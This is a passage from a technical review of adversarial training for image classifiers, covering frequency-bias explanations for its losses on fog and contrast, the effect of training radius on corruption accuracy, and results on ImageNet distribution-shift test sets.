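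This explains why low-frequency training may be difficult or have drawbacks, but not why the same model became more robust to low-frequency waves and less robust to fog. A more likely explanation is that fog noise reproduces the strengths of fog's waves but not their arrangement. In real or simulated fog, the waves line up to form a cloud that lightens the scene, while in fog noise they are arranged randomly. A heat map can't show the effect of this difference because each test behind it adds only one wave.

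In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) say Yin and colleagues concluded from this experiment that low-frequency training doesn't protect against low-frequency changes. They report that it does, because in their own tests models trained on adversarial perturbations restricted to one frequency band withstood attacks in that band. But Yin and colleagues had also found better robustness to low-frequency waves. The protection didn't transfer to fog, which Maiya and colleagues didn't test.

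### The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

The frequency explanation is appealing partly because many researchers thought of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. If they were, a model trained to resist them would learn to ignore high frequencies. Several early defences relied on the same belief when they used JPEG compression to remove fine detail before classification.

Yin and colleagues ran the PGD attack on every CIFAR-10 test image and took the Fourier transform of the changes that succeeded. The changes that fooled the standard model were spread across all frequencies, so they had a larger share of high frequencies than photographs have. Those that fooled the adversarially trained model were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of natural images. Removing high frequencies therefore can't make a model safe, because an attacker can search for errors in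 the frequencies that remain.

The result also depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a model's top score. For a standard CIFAR-10 model these were high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. For standard models trained on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version with fewer classes, the most influential frequencies were already in the low to middle range, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. When attacks were limited to one frequency at a time, adversarial training reversed which frequencies the CIFAR-10 model was more and less robust to. On the two larger datasets, it improved robustness across the whole spectrum but left the pattern largely unchanged. Shrinking the larger images didn't remove the difference between datasets, so image size isn't the cause.

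Maiya and colleagues conclude that the claimed shift from high to low frequencies is "not entirely true". Their finding is a problem for the frequency explanation of fog, because accuracy on fog fell much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the shift that should cause the drop seems smaller on ImageNet.

Adversarial training must teach a model more than a preference for low frequencies. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 model only on low-pass filtered images. It reached 92.0% accuracy on clean images but 0.05% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained model under the same attack. The attack succeeded by perturbing the low frequencies that the model used.

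Huang and colleagues also found a preference for low frequencies. When a filter left only an 8-by-8 block of the lowest frequencies in the test images, the standard model scored 17.9%, the model trained on filtered images 45.3%, and the adversarially trained model 57.8%. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) also attribute part of the robustness of such models to this preference.

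### Measures that replace the heat map

A heat map needs a separate test for every frequency, and its appearance depends on the chosen length v. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which PGD also computes at each step. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's frequency components. One pass through the model therefore gives its sensitivity to every frequency.

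Call the transformed gradient F, with the zero frequency at its center, and let r(u, v) be the distance of a component from the center, rounded to a whole number. The sensitivity at frequency k is the share of the total power that lies in the ring at distance k:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

On average over 1,000 images per dataset, standard ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones, and standard CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies. Adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested. The frequency spectrum of PGD perturbations nearly matched that of the attacked model's sensitivity, which makes sense because PGD follows the gradient.

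On ImageNet, this supports Yin and colleagues more than the results of Maiya and colleagues do. The two teams divide the spectrum differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. A higher low-frequency share doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more sensitive to low frequencies, because adversarial training could reduce sensitivity at every frequency but reduce it proportionally more at high ones. The gradient also describes the model's response only to very small changes in an image, and fog changes an image a lot.

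Other measures give still different results. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) finds the strictest low-pass filter under which a model still classifies each image correctly, and averages these cut-offs. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used a method from research on human vision. They added noise in one frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to lower a person's or network's accuracy to 50%. The bands where a little noise is enough form the channel. This channel was one octave wide in people, so its top frequency was twice its bottom one, and between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide in 76 networks. Stronger adversarial training widened the networks' channels.

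A wider channel means that noise does harm in more bands, which seems to contradict the heat maps. The likely reason is that the test images had only 20% of their original contrast. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point out that adversarially trained models do poorly on such images even without added noise. When they repeated the test with a correction for this and with all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16 broad ones, the adversarially trained models clustered at the narrow end.

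### Models made to rely on low frequencies

A more direct test of the explanation is to give a model a low-frequency bias without adversarial training and see whether it fails in fog. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the share of the model's sensitivity above a cut-off frequency. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) used a similar penalty on CIFAR-10 in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*. The results below are accuracies in percent. Those for ImageNet are for a subset of 25 classes at the second of five severity levels, and those for CIFAR-10 are averages over all five levels.

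| Dataset and training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, standard | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet subset, low-frequency penalty | 83.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-10, low-frequency penalty | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 |

The penalised models handle fog about as well as the standard ones, while the adversarially trained models lose about 30 points on both datasets. A weaker penalty on the ImageNet subset gave 43.5% on fog, also close to the standard model.

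The penalties used by Krishnamachari and colleagues were probably strong enough to create a real low-frequency bias in their models. When a severe low-pass filter removed most of the detail from CIFAR-10 images, their penalised model scored 78.3%, the adversarially trained model 67.5% and the standard model 18.6%. In a comparable test on the ImageNet subset, the weakly penalised model scored 67.8%, the adversarially trained model 54.3% and the standard model 54.2%. By this measure, adversarial training on larger images hardly increased the ability to work from low frequencies, yet the adversarially trained model was the one that failed in fog.

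*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) found the same mismatch on a different set of test images. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 3 barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on low-pass filtered images, from 39.0% to 40.3%, but cut its accuracy on images with altered contrast from 83.6% to 32.1%.

Frequency bias may still affect how much accuracy an adversarially trained model loses. Chan and colleagues combined their penalty with one-step adversarial training. Without the penalty, the model scored 63.0% on fog. Pushing it towards high frequencies raised the score to 67.2%, and pushing it towards low frequencies lowered it to 56.6%. Yin and colleagues would predict this direction, but the first two scores varied by about 4 points between training runs, so the gain from the high-frequency push is uncertain.

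These results seem to conflict with the filter experiment, in which the low-pass models lost accuracy on fog. The results may differ because a filter deletes fine detail, so the model can't use it when fog obscures the large-scale content. A penalty makes the model less sensitive to fine detail but leaves the detail in the image.

### Photographs that only one model gets right

The frequency explanation also applies to clean photographs. If standard models rely on fine detail that adversarially trained models ignore, that detail should sometimes mislead the standard models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases by sorting the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by which of two models, one standard and one adversarially trained, classified them correctly.

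For their main pair, two ResNet-50 models, of which one had adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 1, the counts were:

| | Adversarially trained model right | Adversarially trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model right** | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| **Standard model wrong** | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The adversarially trained model is 5.7 points less accurate overall, because only the standard model is right on 10.0% of the images and only the adversarially trained model is right on 4.3%. Across six pairs of models with small training radii, the first share ranged from about 8% to 12% and the second from 4.3% to 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues call the images that only the adversarially trained model gets right "jammed", because they think fine detail interferes with the standard model's classification of them.

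To test this, Zhang and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to the images and ran the standard model again. It now classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. On the images that only the standard model had got right, a stricter filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Their choice of images exaggerates how strongly these results support the frequency explanation. The standard model gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so altering those images cannot lower its score.

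In another of their tests, cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the rest, which barely changes the picture, moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set, compared with about 680 that the filter corrected. The crop also brought 873 new images into the set, so the total slightly increased. Most of these errors seem to be unstable, in that many small alterations would fix them but cause similar errors in other images. Which images count as jammed also depends on the models. Pairs of models with different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined jammed images.

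Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both models classified correctly. If the fine detail were misleading in itself, the standard model should often give the hybrid the same wrong label as the jammed image. It did so in 0.17% of random pairs, barely above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. When they split a jammed image into high and low frequencies and recombined them, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases, so the procedure itself does not explain the low rate in the hybrids.

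Fine detail can therefore mislead a standard model, but only in its original place in its own picture. Arrangement also mattered in the fog-noise experiment, where matching the strengths of the waves without their arrangement failed to prepare a model for fog. A method that only measures how much energy lies at each frequency will miss both results.

### Predicting the effect on a new corruption

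If a large share of an untested corruption is high-frequency, it is reasonable to expect adversarial training to help on small images. This prediction is much less reliable on larger images. In Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet tests, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on all three kinds of noise, although JPEG compression of the test images may have contributed. Gavrikov and colleagues also found that it lowered accuracy under uniform random noise, from 38.0% to 26.1%, where the frequency explanation predicts a gain.

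Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training and found no meaningful link between how strongly a model favours low frequencies and its average accuracy on corrupted images. Among the adversarially trained models alone, a stronger low-frequency bias was associated with lower accuracy. However, those models differed mainly in the norm and radius of the training attack, so the bias may just reflect how strong the adversarial training was.

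The prediction is weakest for low-frequency corruptions. *FastDINOv2* (2025) puts brightness, contrast, fog and frost in one low-frequency group, following Yin and colleagues. Chan and colleagues gave each corruption a score that rises with its low-frequency content, and four of the highest-scoring corruptions have very similar scores. The last two columns show how much of its clean accuracy each CIFAR-10 model keeps.

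| Corruption | Low-frequency score | Standard (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.85 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Saturation | 12.28 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Contrast | 12.14 | 80.7 | 51.9 |
| Brightness | 12.01 | 98.3 | 95.8 |

Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on fog and contrast, but reduces it very little on brightness and not at all on saturation. Frequency can't explain this pattern, because contrast falls between saturation and brightness on the frequency score. A better explanation may be that fog and low contrast both make an object fainter against its background, while brightening an image preserves most of the difference between the two. A model trained to ignore small changes in pixel values might also ignore faint outlines. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why Gavrikov and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when contrast changed but hardly move when a filter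 removed fine detail.

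## How the size of the training perturbation changes the result

Most of the adversarially trained models described so far were trained to withstand attacks at radii chosen for security, such as 8/255. Many researchers concluded from such models that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, or even makes models worse at handling them. Kireev and colleagues objected that earlier papers had tested public models without adjusting the radius. The two ImageNet networks that lost 10 points on ImageNet-C in Rusak and colleagues' tests were such models. The CIFAR-10 network on which Ford and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points was also one, so the radius was not the only reason for the disagreement.

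### The best radius for corruptions

Kireev and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% at ε = 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%. Training with an ℓ2 limit did slightly better, reaching 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C at its best radius, 0.1.

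They picked each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could favour a radius that happens to suit those corruptions. Using the four tuning corruptions instead gave the same radii on CIFAR-10.

The drop below standard training at 8/255 may be specific to this network. Yin and colleagues found a gain at a security radius, as did Ford and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Ford and colleagues' to the network and the training settings. A small radius still looks better for large networks. Kireev and colleagues used small radii on a much wider network and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2 training, while Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 80.9%.

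*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports a second sweep with similar results. A ResNet-18 did best at 2/255, with 82.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and its accuracy fell with every further increase, to 69.4% at 12/255. A wider network also did best at 2/255 and fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. A ResNet-18 with standard training scored only 66.0%, but it was a weak baseline, with a clean accuracy of 85.6%. The sweep is therefore better evidence about which radius is best than about the gain over standard training.

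Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at large radii to lower clean accuracy, since a network that makes more mistakes on clean images will usually make more on corrupted ones too. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a similar link between clean and corrupted accuracy in vision transformers, a different type of network. Tightening an internal bottleneck lowered clean accuracy and also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robustness to attacks was low throughout.

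Lower clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. In the second sweep, going from 2/255 to 12/255 lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 5 points but its accuracy on corruptions by 13 points. The paper suggests that networks trained at small radii produce internal values farther from zero, so a corruption is less likely to switch a unit on or off. Its evidence for this is only correlational.

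### Fog and contrast lose at every radius

Kireev and colleagues also broke down the ℓ2 results by corruption. The table gives percent accuracy for a selection, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard | ε = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
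| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

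The best radius varies tenfold between corruptions, from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. No radius helps on fog or contrast. Even at 0.01, which allows a change of less than three steps in a single pixel value, accuracy falls by 2 points on fog and 4 on contrast.

At 0.1, the best radius on average, accuracy is 11 points lower on fog and 13 points lower on contrast, although clean accuracy is only 1.5 points lower. The network keeps 83% of its clean accuracy on fog and 68% on contrast, compared with 93% and 80% for the standard network. Both networks have the same architecture and training settings, so this is stronger evidence of harm on contrast than the earlier comparisons, which depended on the choice of standard network.

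Tuning the radius improves the summary scores. At radius 0.1, the mCE is about 80 relative to the standard network, whereas Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an mCE of 108 relative to their own standard network. Performance improves on 12 of the 15 corruptions, but the network still makes almost twice as many mistakes in fog as the standard one.

Averages over groups of corruptions can also hide the loss. Kireev and colleagues write that ℓ2 training helped every group, and their figures confirm this for noise, blur and digital corruptions. But for the weather group as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, average accuracy in the same figures falls from 86.3% with standard training to 85.8% with ℓ2 training, because the loss on fog slightly outweighs the gains on snow and frost.

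### Larger images

Kireev and colleagues compared radii on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet class, because a sweep on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. Accuracy on the subset's corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training. The best ℓ2 radius was 0.05. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by about a thirtieth of one 8-bit step.

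The ℓ2 gain comes from the heavier corruptions. Accuracy at the highest severity rose from 25.4% to 27.9%, while accuracy at the lowest fell from 70.9% to 70.1%. A small radius therefore avoids the large losses that Rusak and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C, but it brings little benefit.

Kireev and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, ℓ2 training reduced it from 16.6% to 10.5%, though it rose slightly on clean images, from 2.9% to 3.7%. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with ℓ2 training but rose to 12.4% with ℓ∞ training. Good calibration doesn't imply good accuracy. A network that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but useless, and on CIFAR-10-C calibration error tended to keep falling at large radii, where accuracy was falling too.

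### Why worst-case changes can beat random noise

Training on images with added Gaussian noise is a simpler alternative to adversarial training. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, accuracy on corrupted images reached 80.5%, 3 percentage points lower than with ℓ2 adversarial training. They attribute the gap to where the noisy images lie.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each of an image's n pixel values. The squared changes add up to about nσ², so the ℓ2 length of the noise is close to σ√n. With n = 3,072 and σ = 0.05, this is 2.77, and the length rarely differs from that by more than a few percent. Nearly all noisy copies therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere around the clean image. Noise training lowers the average loss on that surface, while adversarial training lowers the maximum loss in a ball:

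$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{n}}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

If the maximum loss over the ball is low, the loss is low everywhere inside it, including at the clean image in the centre and at all mildly noisy images. A low average loss on the surface does not guarantee low loss at these interior points.

Kireev and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 images while adding noise of gradually increasring strength. For the network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest at a noise level just under 0.05 and rose with either more or less noise. They call this adaptation to one strength of noise σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network didn't show it.

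The two methods also use perturbations of very different sizes. The best ℓ2 radius for adversarial training was 0.1, while the noise was about 28 times as large. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that a tiny step in some directions leads to an error. An attack finds those directions, so adversarial training can stay close to the clean image.

σ-overfitting has a simple remedy, which Rusak and colleagues had already used: add noise to only half of each batch and leave the other half clean. With this scheme and σ = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 85.0%, which is better than ℓ2 adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, noise on every image lowered accuracy on corruptions to 46.7%, while noise on half of each batch raised it to 55.2%, though clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. The remedy is incomplete, because that network's loss still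 had a bump at intermediate noise levels.

These scores favor noise training because three of the 15 test corruptions are types of noise. The table therefore includes an average over the other 12, calculated from Kireev and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | All 15 | Without noises | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
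| Gradient penalty | 93.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 68.1 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.4 |
| Noise on half of each batch | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 68.6 |

When noise corruptions are excluded, ℓ2 adversarial training and training with noise on half of each batch perform about equally well. Adversarial training is clearly better only than training with noise on every image, which does slightly worse than standard training. Rusak and colleagues also found that well-tuned noise helps with other corruptions. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to half of each batch raised an ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy on non-noise corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%.

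The gradient penalty discourages rapid changes in the loss around each training image. When the training perturbations are very small, it is mathematically equivalent to both noise training and adversarial training. But it produces much smaller gains, so it can't account for the gains from those two methods.

AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together but normalises the two kinds separately inside the network. At test time it uses only the normalisation settings for clean images. Compared with standard training, it loses only 0.3 points on fog but still loses 8 on contrast. Every other method in the table also does worse than standard training on both corruptions.

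### Limiting the change by perceptual distance

ℓ2 length is a poor guide to how much a corruption matters. Heavy fog and a large change in brightness have similar lengths, around 10 and 13, but networks cope much better with the brightness change. The length of the elastic distortion even shrinks as its severity increases. As *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out, a corruption can have a large norm and still leave the correct label unchanged.

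Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It feeds two images x and x′ through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l and α_l for the weight given to that layer. As severity increased, LPIPS correlated more strongly with a standard network's error rate than ℓ2 length did (0.96 versus 0.81 on average).

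Training against every change within a given LPIPS distance is expensive because no formula exists for pulling an image back to the limit. Kireev and colleagues' version, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), changes the activations directly:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the activations of several layers.
2. Shift each of them along its gradient, up to a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer.
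3. Update the weights to lower the loss with all the shifts in place.

The relaxed method does not require an actual image to produce the shifted activations. Training with it on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary one-step adversarial training and 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method.

RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, less than a point better than ℓ2 training on each. On fog it scored 76.7%, slightly worse than ℓ2 training. RLAT helped more when combined with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. Adding RLAT to AugMix raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images. When AugMix also used a loss term that rewards consistent predictions across the copies, adding RLAT raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C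 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100.

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C doesn't depend on the perceptual distance. AugMix with ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training reached 88.3% accuracy, or 89.0% with the extra loss term.

### Attacks call for a larger radius than corruptions

The sweep in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* includes attacks on the same ResNet-18 networks. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the attacks use 20-step PGD.

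| Training radius | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 66.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 88.3 | 81.8 | 41.5 | 7.7 |
| 2/255 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| 4/255 | 88.1 | 80.2 | 65.5 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 12/255 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 52.5 |

Training worked best against an attack when its radius was larger than the attack's. Training at 8/255 worked best against attacks at 4/255, and training at 12/255, the largest radius tested, worked best against attacks at 8/255. For corruptions, the best training radius was 2/255. Training at 2/255 instead of 8/255 raised the score on corruptions by 6.5 points but lowered it by 29 points under attacks at 8/255.

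Recent papers confirm that larger radii reduce clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% at 4/255 to 67.7% at 16/255. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found slightly lower test accuracy at 8/255 than at 4/255. Clean accuracy alone isn't enough to choose the best radius for corruptions, because accuracy on corruptions can fall much faster. The two corruption sweeps cover CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so the best radius for a large modern network could be different.

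Kireev and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that the goals of resisting attacks and resisting corruptions are "not completely aligned". They also argued that large perturbations may matter for security but are not a realistic threat in most computer vision tasks. If so, most developers could choose the smaller radius, but not those who have to guard against both attacks and bad weather.

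Papers can report good results on both corruption tests and attack tests by using different networks for each. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) set the training radius to 1/255 for its corruption tests, but its attack tests include networks trained at 8/255. These results show what the training method can do at each radius, but they don't show that any one network does well on both tests. To claim both, a developer has to run both tests on the network that will be used.

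## Results on new photographs, viewpoints and styles

The corruption results all come from edited copies of the original test photographs. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues test whether adversarial training helps with other kinds of change. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models and ten test sets. They adversarially trained twelve of the models themselves, using three-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

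Three of the ten test sets are close to the training images: the ordinary validation set, the same photographs with revised labels, and ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure. A fourth is ImageNet-C, and the other six differ more from the training images, in various ways.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ObjectNet | photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and camera viewpoints |
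| ImageNet-V | images of 3D objects from viewpoints that an attack algorithm chose to cause errors |
| ImageNet-A | unmodified photographs that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the objects |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches |
| Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet photographs redrawn by a style-transfer program, which changes their texture |

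### Losses on viewpoint, gains on style

The table compares standard and adversarial training for three architectures: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNext-L, and the vision transformer ViT-B. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are 100 minus the mCE relative to AlexNet. Higher is better in every column.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ConvNext-L, standard | ConvNext-L, adversarial | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, adversarial |
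|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9 | 66.1 | 84.3 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 73.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 74.2 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet-V | 12.5 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 | 2.6 | 41.3 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
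| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 23.3 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 40.7 | 34.3 | 36.6 |

Adversarial training halves the ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet and reduces ConvNext-L's by about a third. Both networks lose around 40% of their accuracy on ImageNet-V. However, both improve on ImageNet-R and Stylized-ImageNet, even though they make more mistakes on clean photographs.

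Eleven architectures in the benchmark have both a standard version and one that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially. For all eleven, the adversarially trained version is less accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V but more accurate on Stylized-ImageNet. It is also more accurate on ImageNet-R for ten of them and on sketches for eight. Three XCiT transformers that another team had trained adversarially also gained 1 to 3 points on ImageNet-R, but lost up to a point on Stylized-ImageNet.

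Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a stronger reliance on shape. A cartoon keeps an object's outline but changes its texture, so a model that depends less on texture has an advantage. Moving the camera instead changes the outline and leaves the texture much the same. However, in their conclusions they list style transfer among the changes that adversarially trained models handle badly, which contradicts their own scores.

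ObjectNet changes the background, rotation and viewpoint together, so its scores can't show which of them lowers accuracy. Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on backgrounds. ImageNet-V tests viewpoint more directly, but its viewpoints come from a search for ones that cause errors, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a model would fail at the angles found in ordinary photographs.

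The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Liu and colleagues took most of the standard models ready-made but used heavy augmentation in their own adversarial training, including random image transformations and blends of two pictures. Augmentation could account for some of the gains on changed styles. But the gains don't depend on one team's recipe, since two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from other teams scored close to the results in the table, with 38.3% and 39.4% on ImageNet-R and 11.7% and 12.5% on Stylized-ImageNet.

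### Why the ImageNet-A scores mislead

On ImageNet-A, adversarial training seems to have opposite effects on the two convolutional networks. The ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 0.1% to 2.6%, while ConvNext-L's falls from 41.3% to 14.1%. Most of this difference comes from how the images were selected. The dataset includes only photographs that a standard ResNet-50 had misclassified, so a standard ResNet-50 scores almost zero by construction, and nearly any other network will get a few right. Even VGG13, an older and less accurate network with standard training, scores 2.2%.

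The selection of images for ImageNet-A also exaggerates differences between better models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training lowered ConvNext-L's clean accuracy by 6 points, so a large drop on ImageNet-A was to be expected. The adversarially trained ConvNext-L still does better on ImageNet-A than a standard ResNet-152 with the same clean accuracy, which scores 6.4%.

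### The vision transformer that improved

ViT-B is the main exception in ARES-Bench. Adversarial training raised its score on ImageNet-C by 2 points and its accuracy on ImageNet-R by 18, while lowering its accuracy on clean images by only 2. Its average over all ten test sets rose from 35.8 to 39.1.

The adversarially trained ViT-B started from random weights, so pre-training on a larger collection of images cannot explain its results. Liu and colleagues list 300 passes through the training data and no pre-trained model in their settings for transformers. A separate experiment on pre-training confirms that the benchmark model was not pre-trained, because the experiment's ViT-B without pre-training has the same clean accuracy and the same accuracy under two strong attacks. When they started from CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, clean accuracy on the images sampled for the attacks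 fell from 74.7% to 69.0%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as extra training data for ViTs, which need more examples than convolutional networks because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images. That may be right, but ViT-B is also a weak baseline. With standard training, it reaches 75.8% on clean images, whereas Swin-B, a transformer of about the same size, reaches 83.4%. The larger ViT-L reaches only 75.2%, which suggests that the standard training recipe didn't suit the ViT models. Adversarial training lowered Swin-B's ImageNet-C score from 45.6 to 39.3.

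The exception is also narrower than it looks from the average. The smaller ViT-S lost 4 points on ImageNet-C, and ViT-B itself lost accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-V and ImageNet-A. ViT-B's gains came from changed styles and corruptions, while its accuracy on new viewpoints fell.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

Dividing a network's score by its clean accuracy corrects only roughly for a general loss of accuracy. Taori and colleagues developed a more careful correction and applied it to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They call the result effective robustness:

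$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

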